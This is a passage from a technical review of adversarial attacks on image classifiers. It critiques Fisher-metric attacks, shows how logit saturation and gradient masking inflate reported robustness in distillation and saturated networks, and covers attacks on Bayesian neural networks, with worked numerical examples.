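The two lengths sum to ε, so the perturbation is always within budget, but part of the budget goes unused if the second step turns away from the first. For example, when the toy classifier predicts (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the ℓ2 budget is 0.75, the second step turns by 32 degrees, towards a direction that raises the probability of C.

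| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| OSSA | 0.750 | 0.1437 |
| TSSA | 0.721 | 0.1438 |
| TSSA, stretched to the full budget | 0.750 | 0.157 |
| Three PGD steps on the KL | 0.750 | 0.165 |

The second direction is better, but the final perturbation is shorter than ε, which cancels almost all of the gain. Rescaling it to length ε would easily fix this. The PGD run did better still with three backward passes, whereas TSSA needs six, one for each of the three labels at two inputs. None of the four perturbations changes the predicted label.

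### Fooling rates

Tron and colleagues measure the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. They first tested a small XOR network on 5,000 random points, with budgets from 0 to 0.5. TSSA had a higher fooling rate than OSSA at reasonable budgets, and its largest advantage was about twice as great near the centre of the square as over the whole square. A long straight step near the centre tends to overshoot into the opposite corner, which has the same label, and a second step can correct the direction.

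They then trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST and attacked the whole test set, comparing TSSA with OSSA and with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite. They ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10. The table gives MNIST fooling rates, in per cent, for two activation functions.

| ℓ2 budget | OSSA, ReLU | TSSA, ReLU | AutoAttack, ReLU | OSSA, sigmoid | TSSA, sigmoid | AutoAttack, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
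| 0.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| 1.0 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 33.9 | 32.4 |
| 1.5 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 71.6 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| 2.0 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| 3.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| 4.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

TSSA beats OSSA at every budget in the table, by up to 5.2 percentage points. The abstract's claim that TSSA is "more efficient at all levels of available budget" is true compared with OSSA but not with AutoAttack, which does better on both networks at budgets of 1.5 and above, by up to 6.1 points.

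TSSA's small lead over AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 may simply come from allowing pixel values outside the valid range. AutoAttack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, but the published TSSA algorithm has no such step. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0, and only TSSA can lower them.

According to Tron and colleagues, the gap between TSSA and OSSA is small at low budgets because a straight line is accurate enough there, and small at high budgets because the geometry is too non-linear even for two steps. The table suggests a simpler reason for the small gap at high budgets. At a budget of 4, both attacks fool the network on more than 99% of the images, so their success rates can hardly differ.

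### Curvature, or just a second gradient?

Tron and colleagues take TSSA's advantage over OSSA as proof that the curvature of the network matters for attacks. To make curvature explicit, they write the squared length of the second step as

wᵀG(x + v)w ≈ ‖w̄‖² + ⅓ w̄ᵀR_v w̄.

Here w̄ is w expressed in coordinates adapted to the metric at x, and R_v comes from the Riemann curvature tensor, which describes how the metric differs from that of a flat space.

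This curvature tensor cannot explain the results. The Fisher metric on label distributions is that of a sphere of radius 2, which has constant curvature ¼. Wherever G has its full rank of K − 1, a surface transverse to the leaves is locally isometric to that sphere under the pullback metric, so its curvature is the same for every network and every input, robust or not. With two labels, the surface is only a curve and the tensor is zero. The formula then reduces to G(x), and the second step repeats the direction of the first. Yet TSSA still did better than OSSA on the XOR network, which has two labels.

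Networks do differ in how their leaves bend relative to the pixel axes. This bending is called extrinsic curvature, and it is what Tron and colleagues actually plot for XOR, as the rate at which the direction across the leaves turns. The algorithm they tested responds to this bending by recomputing G at x + v and does not use the curvature formula.

Any attack that recomputes its direction does the same. With two labels, the top eigenvector is the gradient of the difference between the logits, up to sign, so TSSA is exactly two normalised gradient steps. With more labels, it is a shorter version of an attack that Zhao and colleagues had already run, which recomputes OSSA's eigenvector at every step. The second step also doesn't follow a geodesic in general, because a geodesic turns smoothly, while the top eigenvector jumps to a perpendicular direction when the two largest eigenvalues swap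 order.

PGD on the KL divergence also has the advantage of measuring change from the original prediction p at every step. TSSA's second step maximises the change from the prediction at x + v, so it may partly undo the first step's effect.

Tron and colleagues argue that AutoAttack is not a fair comparison, since some of its components take 100 steps and TSSA takes two. But step counts understate how much computation TSSA needs. On MNIST it computes the gradients of ten labels at two inputs, which takes 20 backward passes, as many as 20 steps of PGD. With the 1,000 labels of ImageNet it would need 2,000, and they acknowledge that computing the whole Jacobian may be intractable for very large networks. Separating the benefit of the Fisher matrix from that of evaluating the gradient at a second point would require running PGD with two steps and with 20, but the paper's MNIST tables include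 neither.

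## Where the local approximation breaks down

The quadratic approximation can fail badly even for a linear classifier with two labels. Suppose an input x lies at ℓ2 distance 1 from the decision boundary, and let c be the gap between the two logits at x. The gap falls by c per unit of distance towards the boundary. Changing c only rescales the logits, so the robust radius is 1 for every value of c.

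For two labels, λ is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gap's gradient. Here λ = c²p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−c)) is the probability of the predicted label. At the boundary both labels have probability ½, and the exact KL from the original prediction is log 2 − H(p). The approximation therefore predicts the radius r that solves ½λr² = log 2 − H(p).

| c | p | λ | Estimated KL at the boundary | Exact KL at the boundary | Predicted radius | True radius |
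|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.111 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.439 | 0.220 | 0.407 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 4.7 | 0.991 | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.642 | 2.55 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 0.0023 | 0.693 | 17.5 | 1 |

The prediction is accurate for an uncertain classifier but more than 17 times too large at c = 10. Raising c steepens the logit gap, which increases λ, but also shrinks p(1 − p), which reduces it. The steeper gap has the larger effect up to about c = 2.4. Beyond that, the classifier saturates and λ falls roughly as c²e^(−c). Ranking these five classifiers by λ would place c = 0.1 and c = 10 as the most robust, although all five make identical decisions on every input.

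The approximation's error bounds allow an error this large, because changing the label requires the logit gap to change by its full width. With a range of 10, the KL can be up to 440 times the estimate, and here it is 305 times the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless interpret a small λ at a confident input as the sign of a "stable and robust region". For such inputs they derive λ ≈ e^(−g)‖∇g‖², where g is the logit gap and ∇g its gradient. In a linear two-label model, the robust radius is g/‖∇g‖, which uses the same two quantities. Scaling up the logits leaves this ratio unchanged but eventually drives λ toward zero, because e^(−g) shrinks faster than ‖∇g‖² grows. At c = 10 the ratio is 10/10 = 1, the correct radius. The ratio is also a local estimate, but it approximates the logits instead of the KL divergence, so softmax saturation does not affect it.

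This classifier is easy to attack even when λ is small. A single gradient step, rescaled to a length just over 1, changes the label at both c = 1 and c = 10.

### What rescaling does to the direction

With more than two labels, the scale of the logits also affects the top eigenvector. The next table shows results for the toy classifier at (2, 1) with its logits multiplied by three different factors. The true robust radius is 0.71 in all three cases.

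| Factor | λ | Predicted radius | Length at which the eigenvector changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 12.4 | 0.71 |

The factor of 10 gives by far the worst radius but the best direction. At that scale B has a probability of about 5 in 100,000 and C about 2 in a billion, so C hardly contributes to G. The eigenvector then points along the gradient of the gap between A and B, which is the direction of the shortest path to a new label. With the factor of 0.01, all three probabilities are close to ⅓, so G contains almost no information about which label is most likely or second most likely.

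The eigenvector of a confident classifier can therefore be useful to an attacker even when the eigenvalue does not indicate how robust the classifier is. This holds only while the computer can represent the small probabilities. Single-precision arithmetic rounds e^(−g) to zero once g exceeds about 104, and the matrix then becomes zero and no longer provides a useful eigenvector.

### The length of the path to the boundary

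Measuring the whole path to the boundary with the pullback metric avoids the error in the logistic example. At c = 10 the square root of λ is 0.067 at x, so a path of length 1 would have a Fisher length of 0.067 if the metric stayed constant. Its actual Fisher length is

π/2 − 2 arctan(e^(−c/2)) ≈ 1.56.

The difference arises because λ grows from 0.0045 at x to c²/4 = 25 at the boundary. The first half of the path contributes 0.15 to the length and the second half contributes 1.41, so measuring λ only at x misses nearly all of the length.

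The Fisher length cannot replace the robust radius, however, because it depends only on the original prediction. It approaches π/2 for any two-label classifier that is nearly certain, whether the input is near the boundary or far from it. A length of 1.56 means that an attacker has to move the output by 1.56 to change the label, but it doesn't measure how far the input must move to achieve that.

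Dividing 1.56 by the metric's value at x gives a radius of 23, which is useless because the true radius is 1. The guarantee based on the largest eigenvalue in a ball around x rules out a new label for budgets up to about 0.71, which is below the true radius.

### Saturation as a defence

Saturation can look like robustness in experiments too. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to saturate, inspired by the switch-like behaviour of the branches of biological neurons. They penalised each unit for operating away from the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid unit the penalty is the slope at its current value, and for a ReLU unit it is the activation, which pushes the unit towards zero.

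They attacked the networks on MNIST using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. "Adversarial" means the network also trained on examples from the same attack.

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarial | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6 / 0 | 92.27 / 81.71 | 97.01 / 94.43 |
| ReLU | 98.1 / 0.41 | 92.29 / 91.04 | 95.24 / 94.59 |
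| Convolutional | 99.35 / 5.62 | 99.32 / 83.83 | 99.33 / 98.45 |

The saturated networks did best under attack, although they were never trained on adversarial examples. Stronger attacks also often failed to produce the target label. The Adam optimiser failed for some pairs of digits after 30 million steps, and L-BFGS, which estimates second derivatives, failed for most pairs after 1,000 iterations.

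Nayebi and Ganguli explained the results with the pullback metric. They moved in a straight line between confidently classified images of different digits and plotted the Fisher length of each small step. In ordinary networks this length varied smoothly. In saturated networks it was almost zero most of the way, with sharp peaks where the predicted class changed. They argued that the flat stretches probably hinder gradient-based attacks. At the peaks, only one singular value of J became large, compared with several in ordinary networks. They took this as a further restriction on the attacker.

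But the logistic classifier at c = 10 has the same flat stretch and sharp peak, and its boundary is no further away than at c = 1. The total Fisher length between two nearly certain predictions of different labels is at least about π, so a network that is flatter in one place has to be steeper somewhere else. Robustness depends on how close the nearest peak is to the input. A straight line between two digits does not reveal that distance, since an attacker would look for a shorter route. Having only one sensitive direction also gives little protection, because an attacker can perturb the input along that direction.

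They also set aside the overall scale of the logits as "irrelevant" when describing the geometry, although rescaling the logits alone can cause saturation.

### The reply by Brendel and Bethge

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge offered a simpler explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017). They trained their own networks with the saturation penalty and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the sign method left those images unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

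To remedy this, they computed the gradient on a slightly altered copy of the network. They reduced the gain of the sigmoid units, which controls the steepness of the sigmoid. This barely changed the activations but made the gradients large enough to use. They then applied the resulting perturbation to the original network. The saturated ReLU network had a saturated softmax instead, so they scaled down the activations of its output layer. The table gives the accuracy of both saturated networks.

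| Network | Unaltered images | Ordinary sign method | Sign method with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

This is gradient masking, because adversarial examples existed but the attack could not get a usable direction from the gradients. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would succeed against Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. But Adam and L-BFGS do not provide independent evidence of robustness, because both follow gradients of the cross-entropy loss and depend on the same arithmetic.

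Using logits instead of probabilities does not help when sigmoid hidden units saturate. The Jacobian J is then close to zero, so the gradient of a logit gap is no more usable than the gradient of the loss. The attacker has to restore the gradients inside the network.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produced saturation as a side effect of training. As *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes, the method divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. It first trains a network at a high T and records its probabilities for the training images. It then trains a second network of the same size on these probabilities, also at a high T. The second network is then used at T = 1.

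During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger than usual to compensate for the division by T. Once the division stops, these large logits go straight into the softmax. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST with T = 100, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

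Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of an existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible to 0.45%. That attack used the raw logits and treated every change in them as equally important, even changes that had no effect on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used the softmax output instead, divided the logits by the distillation temperature T to keep the gradients from vanishing, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against a distilled network, their version produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

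In the logistic example, dividing the logits of the c = 10 classifier by 100 turns it into the c = 0.1 classifier, for which the quadratic approximation gives the correct radius. A divergence-based attack can do the same by computing both p and q from the divided logits. This changes the divergence that the attack maximises but not the classifier's decisions. The factor of 0.01 in the toy example suggests that too large a T can cause problems when there are more than two labels.

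Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), tested distilled networks with stronger attacks. The attacks all succeeded on every image, but the paper counts an attack as successful however large the perturbation, so the distances are more informative than the success rate. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of a perturbation that produces a randomly chosen wrong label.

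| Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The paper concludes that distillation adds "almost no value", but this understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations were 82% longer. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary somewhat, or the attack may have found less efficient perturbations. Either way, the change is tiny compared with the effect that a hundredfold increase in the logits has on λ.

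Rounding does not explain every failure either. The sign method still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) returns to the idea of training at a high temperature and reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based untargeted attacks. Saturation can disable these attacks, so the claim needs a test with rescaled logits before it counts as evidence about the decision boundary.

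### A loss that ignores the scale

Croce and Hein showed how much a published robustness figure can depend on the scale of the logits. They ran 100 steps of PGD on an existing CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the measurement much more accurate.

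The ratio of logit differences in AutoAttack, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, makes the choice of a divisor unnecessary:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the toy classifier with logits (2, 1, 0) and correct label A, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. With logits (20, 10, 0) it is still −0.5. The loss reaches zero when another label's logit equals A's and becomes positive when that logit exceeds A's.

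The raw logit gap, DLR's numerator, also avoids the softmax, but it scales with the logits. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using AutoAttack's version of PGD. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the raw gap and 48.53% with DLR. Using only cross-entropy would have overstated average robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

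The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss needs a third logit, so it does not work for two labels. The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) have this problem because they sort scanned ballots into two labels, and they often output exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1). Ordinary training, rather than a deliberate defence, had saturated two of the networks, a small convolutional network and ResNet-20, and floating-point limits made their gradients zero. A modified DLR loss solved the problem.

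*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses the dependence on scale as a defence against attackers who see only the output probabilities. It multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number m at each query. The decisions stay the same, but the attacker can no longer tell whether a change in confidence comes from the perturbation or from m. This defence is weaker if the attacker sees the probabilities of three or more labels. Since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = m(zᵢ − zⱼ), the ratio of two such logarithms does not depend on m. The attacker can therefore cancel m by computing the DLR loss from the probabilities, as long as rounding has not destroyed the probabilities.

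### Recognising gradient masking

Changing the loss is a useful test even when nobody suspects saturation. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence that masks parts of the input and strongly resists standard gradient attacks, but its accuracy was close to zero under PGD with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the spread of the logits substantially improved the result, which suggests that the original defence mainly protected against the cross-entropy gradient.

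A very large budget can also reveal a failed attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than give them all the same label. The reported accuracy therefore had to come from a failed attack. The attack probably failed because an extra logarithm in the loss made the gradients numerically unstable.

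Researchers can also check whether the gradient carries any information by replacing it with noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one compression model, the attack worked about as well with random noise as with the gradient, so the gradient had been of little use. The paper still finds a genuine benefit in more realistic reconstructions, because they improved robustness without making the loss surface more irregular.

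### Kinks and curved logits

Rescaling cannot fix errors that come from the logits themselves. Consider a two-label ReLU network in which the logit gap after a step of length s in a particular direction is

g(s) = 2 − 0.5s − 20 · max(0, s − 0.1).

At s = 0, the prediction is a moderate 0.88 and the gap falls slowly. Dividing the gap by its slope gives an estimated radius of 4 in this direction, and the quadratic approximation of the KL gives 5. But another unit switches on at s = 0.1, and the gap reaches zero at s = 0.195. The switch doesn't affect any derivative at the starting point, because the kink lies outside the linear piece containing that point.

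The usual condition that the network be twice differentiable does not rule out this failure. A ReLU network satisfies it at almost every input, including the starting point here. In a network with smooth activations, the approximation fails where strong curvature makes J change quickly, though without a jump.

One way to look for such errors is to compare the logits with a straight line over the whole distance to the boundary. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) tracks the correct label's logit as the sign attack grows stronger and sums its deviations from linearity. The comparison extends to twice the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it continues past the boundary. The total grows with the scale of the logits, so comparisons between networks should divide it by the size of the logit's drop.

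Measuring linearity on the loss can be misleading. *SORA* (2026) describes a training penalty called ELLE, which draws two random points within the budget and takes a third point on the line between them. It then compares the loss at the third point with the value that linear interpolation predicts. The penalty helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. But a saturated network can pass the same check because it is confident, which keeps its cross-entropy close to zero over most of the region. In the logistic example at c = 10, the loss is only 0.007 halfway to the boundary.

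Some evidence suggests that robust networks have straighter internal representations. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply paths bend in these representations. Adversarial training reduced this curvature in a ResNet50 to below that of the input data. Training for robustness to shifted images reduced it only slightly, and several models that resist image corruptions did not reduce it. One adversarially trained model was an exception. These results concern paths in the internal representations, so they do not establish that the logits are linear over an attack budget.

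Adding second derivatives of the loss does not necessarily solve the problem. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* that second derivatives give an attacker more global information, but they are still evaluated at a single point. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the input equals G, so it shrinks under saturation in the same way.

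Qian and colleagues also discuss SOAR, an earlier training method based on a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss. Networks trained with SOAR were more resistant to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks but remained vulnerable to AutoAttack. Qian and colleagues suggest that the networks had overfitted to one kind of loss. Saturation could also explain this, because a network can shrink both the gradient and G by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

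The KL divergence from the model's own prediction has no linear term, but the loss on a correct label generally does, so a purely quadratic estimate of that loss is incomplete. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) tests such an estimate on 10,240 model-image pairs. At a perturbation size of 0.001, the omitted linear term was typically 10.6 times as large as the quadratic one, and the actual increase in the loss exceeded the estimate for every pair. Even for tiny perturbations, then, ½δᵀGδ should not be used to estimate the increase in this loss.

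In the same experiments, a shift common to all labels could multiply the raw quadratic by 100 while changing the probabilities by less than 10⁻¹³. G avoids this defect because a common shift does not change a variance.

### How far virtual adversarial perturbations reach

Virtual adversarial training computes the direction of its perturbations usually at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the input. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues argue in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* that this restricts the perturbations to a very small area around the input and makes them less effective.

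Their alternative, LVAT, perturbs a latent vector instead of the pixels. A generative model, trained beforehand, produces this vector, which is a compressed or transformed description of the image. LVAT finds the worst change to the vector and converts the result back into an image. A small change to the vector can alter many pixels in a coordinated way. Osada and colleagues report that LVAT outperformed the original method on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

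These results support the use of latent perturbations, but the explanation treats the whole perturbation as local when only the choice of direction is. The original method moves the full budget ε in that direction, and on CIFAR-10 that budget was large enough to nearly destroy the images.

LVAT also chooses its perturbation direction locally. Its pseudocode takes the gradient at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the original latent vector, relies on the same Taylor expansion, and then scales the direction to the full latent budget. Only the set of allowed changes is different, so the improvement may come from perturbations that look more like real images. A test of locality alone would keep the pixel budget fixed and compare directions computed at 10⁻⁶ with those computed at ε.

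## Attacks on Bayesian classifiers

Every classifier so far has had one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead. Its designer chooses a prior distribution, and Bayes' theorem combines this with the training data to give a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. To classify x, the network averages its predictions over the posterior:

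p̄(y|x) = E_w[p(y|x, w)].

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. In practice, the software draws perhaps 100 sets of weights and averages the outputs of the resulting networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference is faster because it samples from a simpler distribution fitted to the posterior.

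### The Fisher matrix of an average

A divergence-based attack has to change p̄, so its input Fisher matrix, written Ḡ here, comes from the gradients of log p̄. Averaging the members' own matrices gives something else. Take two equally likely members with labels A and B, whose logit gaps in favour of A are

2 − x₁ − 3x₂ and 2 − x₁ + 3x₂.

At x = (0, 0), both members give A a probability of 0.881. The average of their Fisher matrices is [[0.105, 0], [0, 0.945]], whose top eigenvector lies along x₂. But moving along x₂ changes the two members' probabilities in opposite directions, so their gradients along x₂ cancel and Ḡ = [[0.105, 0], [0, 0]], whose top eigenvector lies along x₁. Averaging the matrices makes the top eigenvalue nine times too large and rotates the top eigenvector by 90 degrees.

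The average of the members' matrices never underestimates δᵀḠδ. For each label, the gradient of log p̄ is a weighted mean of the members' gradients, with weights proportional to the probability each member gives that label. The square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares, so δᵀḠδ is at most the average of the members' δᵀGδ.

p̄ can still change along a direction in which the members' gradients cancel. A step of length 1 along x₂ gives the members probabilities of 0.993 and 0.269 for A, which average 0.631. The KL from the original prediction is 0.159, although Ḡ predicts zero. A step of the same length along the top eigenvector of Ḡ gives a KL of at most 0.067.

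The predicted label can change too. Suppose that two members take a single input x and have logit gaps of 1 + x and 3 − 4.35x. The gradients of their probabilities cancel at x = 0, up to rounding, but p̄ switches to the other label at x = 1.19.

### Steering the prediction towards a target

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), the attacker chooses a target distribution t and solves

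minimise KL(t||p̄(·|x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The targeted attack moves the output towards a target distribution t, whereas the untargeted attack moves it away from the original prediction. By the soft-label identity, the targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy with t as the label. If t puts all its probability on one wrong label, this is an ordinary targeted attack. A uniform t makes the classifier look uncertain. The search can start at x because the gradient for a single network is Jᵀ(q − t), which is generally nonzero there.

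For an averaged prediction, the gradient is

−E_y[ E_w[∇p(y|x + δ, w)] / E_w[p(y|x + δ, w)] ], with y drawn from t.

The obvious estimate draws M sets of weights and replaces both inner averages with sample means. This estimate is biased, because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. Suppose two equally likely sets of weights give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both probabilities rise at a rate of 0.09 along some input coordinate. The true ratio is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18, but with M = 1 the estimate is either 0.1 or 0.9, so its expected value is 0.5.

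| Weight samples M | Expected value of the estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.340 |
| 4 | 0.237 |
| Unlimited | 0.180 |

With one sample, the expected estimate is the average of the members' log-probability gradients. An attacker who uses this estimate therefore follows the gradient of the members' average loss instead of that of the averaged prediction's loss.

### Multilevel sampling

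Arce and colleagues remove the bias by estimating how much each doubling of the sample changes the ratio. In the example, the first two doublings change its expected value by −0.160 and −0.103. Adding all such changes to the initial 0.500 gives 0.180. Nobody can compute infinitely many terms, so the algorithm picks terms at random:

1. Draw a label y from t.
2. Draw a level ℓ = 0, 1, 2, … with probability ω proportional to 2^(−τℓ), then draw M₀ · 2^ℓ sets of weights.
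3. At level 0, compute the ratio. At any higher level, compute it from all the samples and subtract the average of the ratios from the two halves of the sample.
4. Divide the result by ω, so that rarely chosen levels count in full on average.
5. Average over R such levels, attach the minus sign, take a gradient step and project δ back into the budget.

Using the same samples for the whole and the halves cancels much of the noise. The expected number of weight samples per step is finite when τ exceeds 1 and is about 2.2RM₀ when τ = 1.5. A larger τ requires fewer samples but makes the estimate noisier, because the algorithm divides the high-level terms by smaller probabilities. Arce and colleagues choose τ heuristically.

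The correction is unnecessary if the deployed classifier averages a fixed, stored set of networks, because an attacker who has that set can compute the exact ratio. The experiments do not isolate the benefit of removing bias, because the baseline is a one-step attack that uses the same gradient estimates.

### What the targeted attack achieved

Most of the tests are on regression, where the model predicts a distribution over a number instead of over labels. Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regression on three public datasets. The target was a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the target to the prediction, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

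| Dataset | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.2 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy efficiency | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| California housing | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

A larger budget cannot make the best perturbation worse, so the housing row suggests that the search stopped improving or that noise hid the improvement. Another test on the wine data, using a small Bayesian neural network, suggests the same. An attacker who knew only the seven most predictive of the eleven features did slightly better at small budgets than one who knew everything.

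One of the simpler results conflicts with the paper's formula. For a synthetic linear regression with true coefficients −1 and 2, the paper reports that a perturbation of length 0.2 raises the predicted mean from −0.5 to 1.9. With those coefficients, a perturbation of that length can change the mean by only about 0.45, so the reported length may be in different units.

The classification test used MNIST and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, fitted by variational inference. The network's predictions normally had low entropy for digits and high entropy for letters from notMNIST, a dataset that was not used in training. Arce and colleagues altered the digits to push the predictions towards a uniform distribution, and the letters to push them towards a confident prediction. They also tried a simpler attack that minimises the squared Euclidean distance between p̄ and the target.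 With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the simpler attack almost eliminated the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising the entropy for digits was easier than lowering it for letters.

The KL attack did better than the simpler attack on digits and about equally well on letters. Saturation could explain this, because it makes the gradient of the squared distance almost zero, while the gradient of the KL with respect to a single network's logits, q − t, remains large.

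### The argument that averaging protects

Before this work, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that Bayesian averaging makes such attacks fail. Their theorem assumes unlimited training data, an extremely wide network, an uninformative prior, samples from the true posterior, and data that lie on a smooth surface within the input space. Every network in the posterior then fits the data perfectly, so the loss is constant along the surface, but the data do not constrain its gradient in directions that leave the surface. For every network whose loss has some gradient in those directions, another network fits equally well and has the opposite gradient. The two have equal posterior weight, so their gradients cancel and the expected loss gradient is zero.

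This argument has a gap, because matching each network with an opposite does not prove that the two groups have the same total weight. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version for data on a flat surface. They use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

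A smooth, non-negative loss has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, so if every network has exactly zero loss at x, each network's loss gradient there is zero without any averaging. The later, 2022 version of the theorem also avoids this problem because it is about the gradient of the network's output, which need not be zero for an individual network.

Symmetry explains the flat case. For a fully connected network with the usual Gaussian prior, reflecting the inputs across the surface changes neither the prior nor the training data. The prediction p̄ is therefore the same on both sides, so its slope across the surface is zero. Ḡ then assigns zero length to every direction perpendicular to the surface, which removes the signal a spectral attack would use. But the direction x₂ in the two-member example has the same symmetry, and p̄ changed substantially there after a step of length 1. The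 theorem describes only the slope at x, so it does not guarantee robustness over a realistic budget.

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on 500 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, averaging gradients over 250 posterior samples. They compared both the fast gradient sign method and PGD with random noise that moved every pixel by the full budget. The table gives the percentage accuracy under each.

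| Dataset and inference method | Random noise | Sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

They took these results as support for the theorem. But in three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. An attacker could use that noise, so the high accuracies under PGD reflect a failed attack and overstate the networks' robustness.

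### Testing the claim with working attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind these results and found three problems:

- The attack followed the average of the members' loss gradients. This puts a lot of weight on members that are already wrong, although fooling them further hardly changes p̄.
- Large logits caused numerical overflow, so the gradient was zero for many images.
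- The code applied the softmax function twice. With ten labels, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which flattens the loss.

They corrected the code and divided the logits by 100 when computing the attack. Under 40 steps of PGD, accuracy on MNIST fell to 2.19% for the HMC network and 0.07% for the variational one. Their table lists these figures beside the original 97.0% and 93.8%, but the new tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, three times the original, so the drop does not measure the effect of the coding errors alone.

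Evidence at the original budget of 0.1 also favours Feng and colleagues. They found the same double softmax and averaged gradients in the code of a 2021 paper by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, which shares three authors with the 2020 paper. An HMC network in the 2021 paper appeared to have 40% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, but Feng and colleagues put the true figure at about 6%.

They also trained their own networks and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction with 40 steps of PGD, using ten posterior samples per step. The next table compares the robust accuracy of these networks, in per cent, with that of ordinary networks of the same architecture.

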